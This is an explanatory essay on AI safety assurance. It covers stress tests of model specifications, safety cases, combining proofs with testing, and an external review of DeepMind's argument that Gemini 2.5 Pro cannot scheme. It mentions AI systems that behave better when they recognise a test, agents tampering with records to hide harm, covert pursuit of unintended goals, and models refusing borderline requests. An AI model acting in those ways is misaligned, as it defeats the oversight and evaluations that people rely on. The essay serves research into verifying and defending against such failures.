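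A stricter rule can forbid almost every action. If each of the 100 candidates forbids a random 5% of actions and the robot may act only when none forbids the action, it can perform only 0.6% of actions. If it may act when up to ten candidates forbid the action, it can perform about 99%, but the correct candidate may be among those ten. Realistic candidates would tend to forbid the same actions, so requiring unanimity would rule out fewer actions. Doing nothing is not always safe either, because some candidates will forbid the robot from standing still when somebody has collapsed in front of it.

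The gatekeeper that considered several models of a power grid used the most pessimistic plausible one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that the competing hypotheses can also be about what a safety rule means.

A proof that an action is acceptable under every plausible interpretation is much stronger than a proof based on a single guess, and developers would not have to write the safety rule. However, as with the models of the grid, the correct interpretation has to be among the candidates. The system also needs data about which events are harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce such data to future work. If human labellers consistently overlook one kind of harm, the data will favour the wrong interpretations. An agent might also tamper with the records to hide harm.

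### OpenAI's Model Spec under stress

AI companies have also written specifications in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long documents about how each company's models should behave. Developers use such texts in training, for example by using one model to score another's responses against the written principles.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that these documents handle badly. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

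The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each response from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced wide disagreement among most of them. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models disagree in ordinary conversations, because every request was designed to force a conflict between values. The companies also want their models to behave differently from one another.

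Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges compare the responses of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five responses in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another. This does not prove that the Model Spec is at fault, because the five models might share a fault from training. But when the researchers read such cases, they found real contradictions in it. For example, when a dangerous-sounding request may come from a legitimate scientist, answering can break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

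The text was also sometimes too weak. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not, but the judges found both responses compliant.

The judges often disagreed. Each pair reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses, and their agreement on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. One user asked the model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro considered this compliant because the text allows a model to push back like a conscientious employee, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered it a violation because the text lets users transform their own material.

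A proof needs a condition that is definitely true or false of every response, and the Model Spec does not supply one for the great-grandmother's story. Engineers could make one AI judge the final authority, but a proof would then be about that judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. A proof about a reward model has the same weakness. Where the text truly contradicts itself, no system can satisfy it, so no proof of compliance is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on seven levels and put ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI at only level 2.

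Such a text has advantages over a reward model for guiding an AI system. Anyone can read it and argue with it, and its writers can add an example or an exception where a test exposes a contradiction. People apply laws by weighing conflicting principles, and a trained model can learn to do the same with this text, though how well it does so has to be tested.

### Choosing what is acceptable

More data about people's wishes would not have settled the dispute over fair lending, because both rules were already clear. A system that waited for the rules to agree could not have served the two towns at all. Somebody has to choose between the rules, and the case for involving the people affected is that there may be no correct choice for an AI to discover.

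Acceptable risk is a similar choice. Ammann wants people with different interests to deliberate over the risks and safety specifications that affect them, and to use formal bargaining methods for the disagreements that remain. In 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on such questions. It suggested, among other things, asking the public for risk curves like those used for nuclear power, which limit how often accidents of each size may happen. A curve might allow one accident every 1,000 years that kills ten or more people, and one every million years that kills 1,000 or more. A gatekeeper could use these numbers directly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has not agreed on any such tolerance for AI, and that this leaves developers free to claim their systems are safe by their own thresholds.

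ARIA funded six teams, including one led by Markus Brill on combining people's safety preferences. Brill also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to decide which options a society consents to. Each person ranks the options and marks those she finds acceptable. The method may then permit all, some or none of the options.

Suppose 100 people consider ten rules for when a care robot may act without asking. Sixty-five accept all ten. The other 35 rank the rules the same way and reject the bottom three. If a rule needs support from half the people, all ten pass and the minority has no protection. If it needs 70%, those three fail, but the same 35 people could then block all ten and leave the robot with no rules.

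One of Dong and colleagues' methods gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 35% of the people can block a rule only if every member rejects it and prefers more than 65% of the rules to it. With ten rules, this means at least seven, so the 35 people can protect themselves from their worst three but can't block any others. A variant also guarantees that every permitted option has majority support. In data from elections, AI ethics and moral decisions, methods that lacked a protection in theory also failed to provide it in practice.

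The outcome still depends on who writes the list. If somebody adds ten rules that the 35 people in the minority like even less, they can block only the six of the 20 rules that they like least. Those six are all new, so the three rules they originally blocked now pass.

Even a perfectly fair vote could leave engineers without a specification. Voters might prefer "The robot always treats people with respect" to "The robot lifts a person only after she presses the green button," but only the rule about the button gives engineers something to prove.

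## What assurance is possible without a full specification?

Engineers can prove that a care robot lifts a person only after she presses the green button, but they cannot prove that the lift will not harm her. Evidence for that must come from tests, trials and experience, which give weaker support than a proof but also cover questions that cannot be settled by proof.

### What a clean test record shows

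Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, this limit is about 1%.

If a regulator wants fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the system has to run for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without failing. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 divided by the total hours run, and the copies would have to run for another 1.7 billion hours without a second failure.

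The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A thousand trips along one road are poor evidence about other roads, and some AI systems may recognise a test and behave better during it. The calculation further assumes that the system stays the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. Strictly speaking, the count of trials has to restart from zero after each such change.

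### A safety case for a bank

Engineers in many industries use a safety case to combine different kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

Take the bank whose wrapper refuses any transfer that the customer has not confirmed on a separate screen. The bank wants to claim that customers who use its AI assistant will not lose money through transfers they did not want. It could divide this into four smaller claims:

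| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The wrapper releases a transfer only after the customer confirms it | Formal proof about the wrapper's code |
| Every transfer goes through the wrapper | Inspection of the network, and attempts by hired attackers to get round the wrapper |
| Customers notice a wrong payee or amount before they confirm | Trial with 300 customers |
| Customers cannot lose money to unwanted transfers in any other way | Engineers' list of everything that could go wrong |

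The proof covers anything the language model might do, but the bank's main claim can still fail if any of the other three is false. Suppose the 300 customers in the trial each saw one transfer with a wrong payee, and all of them rejected it. The bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar customers would miss such a mistake. However, a fraudster would choose a payee whose name looks almost right, and the trial may not have included such names.

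The last claim depends on someone thinking of the ways it could fail. For example, the assistant might be able to change the account number stored under a familiar name. A customer who confirmed a transfer to her landlord would then send the money to a thief. Neither a proof about the wrapper nor more trials of the confirmation screen would reveal this problem.

Engineers can replace some of the informal evidence with proofs. If the payment system accepts only orders signed with a secret key, they might prove that no program except the wrapper can read the key. But "transfers they did not want" has no formal definition, so the link from the four claims to the customers' wishes will stay informal.

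### Testing only what the proof leaves out

The bank has to judge for itself how strong its combined evidence is. For some physical systems, software can calculate this. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulations and stated assumptions about a system's parts. The tool calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its specification.

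They studied two simulated systems. One is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at least a set distance from the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera that relies on machine learning, and uses the middle of the three readings. The tool assumes that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. It makes no assumptions about the camera.

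The middle of three numbers always lies within the range between any two of them. So if the radar and the laser are both accurate to within half a metre, the middle reading is too. Suppose the true distance is 30 metres and the radar, laser and camera report 30.4, 29.7 and 55. The system uses 30.4, which is within half a metre of the true distance despite the camera's error. This proof covers the 35% of situations in which both sensors' conditions hold, and the tool simulates only the other 65%.

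The tool combines the parts by adding their failure limits. If the distance is wrong in at most 4% of cases and the brakes underperform in at most 1%, then at most 5% of cases can go wrong. Vin and colleagues assumed a limit of 1% for the brakes, so even perfect sensors could not have raised the overall result above 99%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system as a whole for eight hours gave a lower bound of only 91.55% at the same confidence. The tool's combined method had exceeded that bound after 15 minutes.

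The other system is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay clear of the wall and the ground but also approach them when it is too far away, so hovering forever at a safe distance would be a failure. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of situations. Eight hours of simulation then gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the success rate, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both with 99.9% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, roughly as expected, since the simulations had to cover only 47% of situations.

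The researchers took a long time to write the car's proofs by hand, but Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The verification tool generates the statements to prove directly from the specification, so an AI that writes the proofs cannot weaken those statements.

These limits apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The sensor guarantees are also assumptions, standing in for what a manufacturer might promise. Even with a limit of 94.59%, the braking system could fail in about one case in 18. The method makes better use of a testing budget, but it does not make it feasible to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

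### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Both of these systems had specifications about distances. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications, known ways of failing and a design that stays fixed after approval. Developers of large AI models have none of these and discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They therefore often argue that a model is no riskier than what it replaces, or that it cannot cause the harm in question.

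Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what is happening around it, to do this. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

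A proof checker could verify the logic of this argument in a few lines. If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, the model cannot cause severe harm. The difficulty is showing that the premises are true.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and setting out its structure unusually clearly, but they found serious gaps.

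DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also had not explained whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. Its claim covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

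The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported this premise by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. However, two software failures caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

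The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike example meets their definition. That one example refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also suggests that a model might not need exceptional stealth to get a deliberately harmful change past the same oversight, but it does not show how often a model could do so.

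The reviewers' most general concern is that the argument will eventually stop being valid. It relies on AI models lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case of this kind state which observations would invalidate it.

### Paper safety

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during tests.

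The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers can calculate how a thicker fan blade changes the damage from a bird strike, but nobody can calculate how a change in training will affect a model's honesty. Still, some decisions made early in development provide evidence that later tests cannot. For instance, if developers remove documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data, they have a reason to expect the model to be ignorant of the subject, and that reason does not depend on whether the model is hiding what it knows.

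Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if developers also look for evidence against their own claims, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason not to search thoroughly.

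Outside review is a partial remedy. The closest work to the review of DeepMind's argument, according to its reviewers, is a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.)

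### Proofs about the machinery around a model

Proofs can provide more evidence about safeguards than about a model's goals, because many safeguards are ordinary software. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2026) quotes a researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI and whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is a widely used program for logging in to remote computers securely. A proof about SSH could support a developer's claim that a model cannot leave its servers, just as the proof about the wrapper supports the bank's claim.

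*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that verifying only the parts of a system that engineers can formally define would still greatly reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit the system. The blog post about SSH is more cautious and compares the whole defence to Swiss cheese, even if one module is verified. An attacker who cannot get through that module will look for a weakness elsewhere.

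The software that runs a language model is also a good candidate for verification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), which introduces the Keystone project at Imperial College London and EPFL, points out that this software has an unusually clean specification. A transformer's output is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Fast implementations use complicated shortcuts, such as processing several users' requests together and reusing work from earlier prompts. Engineers would have to prove that these shortcuts do not change the function, with a refinement proof like the one for seL4.

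Such a proof could rule out a bug that lets one user's text affect another user's answer. It would also let test results from a simple, slow implementation carry over to the fast one that customers use, apart from any rounding differences the proof allows. It would not show that any of the answers are good.

Companies that build products on somebody else's model need their own safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which four people played roles at RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, and investigated whether it could use DeepMind's argument about scheming as part of its own safety case. Such a company can make up for weaknesses in the supplier's argument by adding protections to its product. If RobotCorp proved that a separate controller limits the speed of the robot's arm, that limit would hold even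 if DeepMind were wrong about the model's stealth. RobotCorp would still have to rely on evidence about the model for claims about the advice the robot gives its owner.
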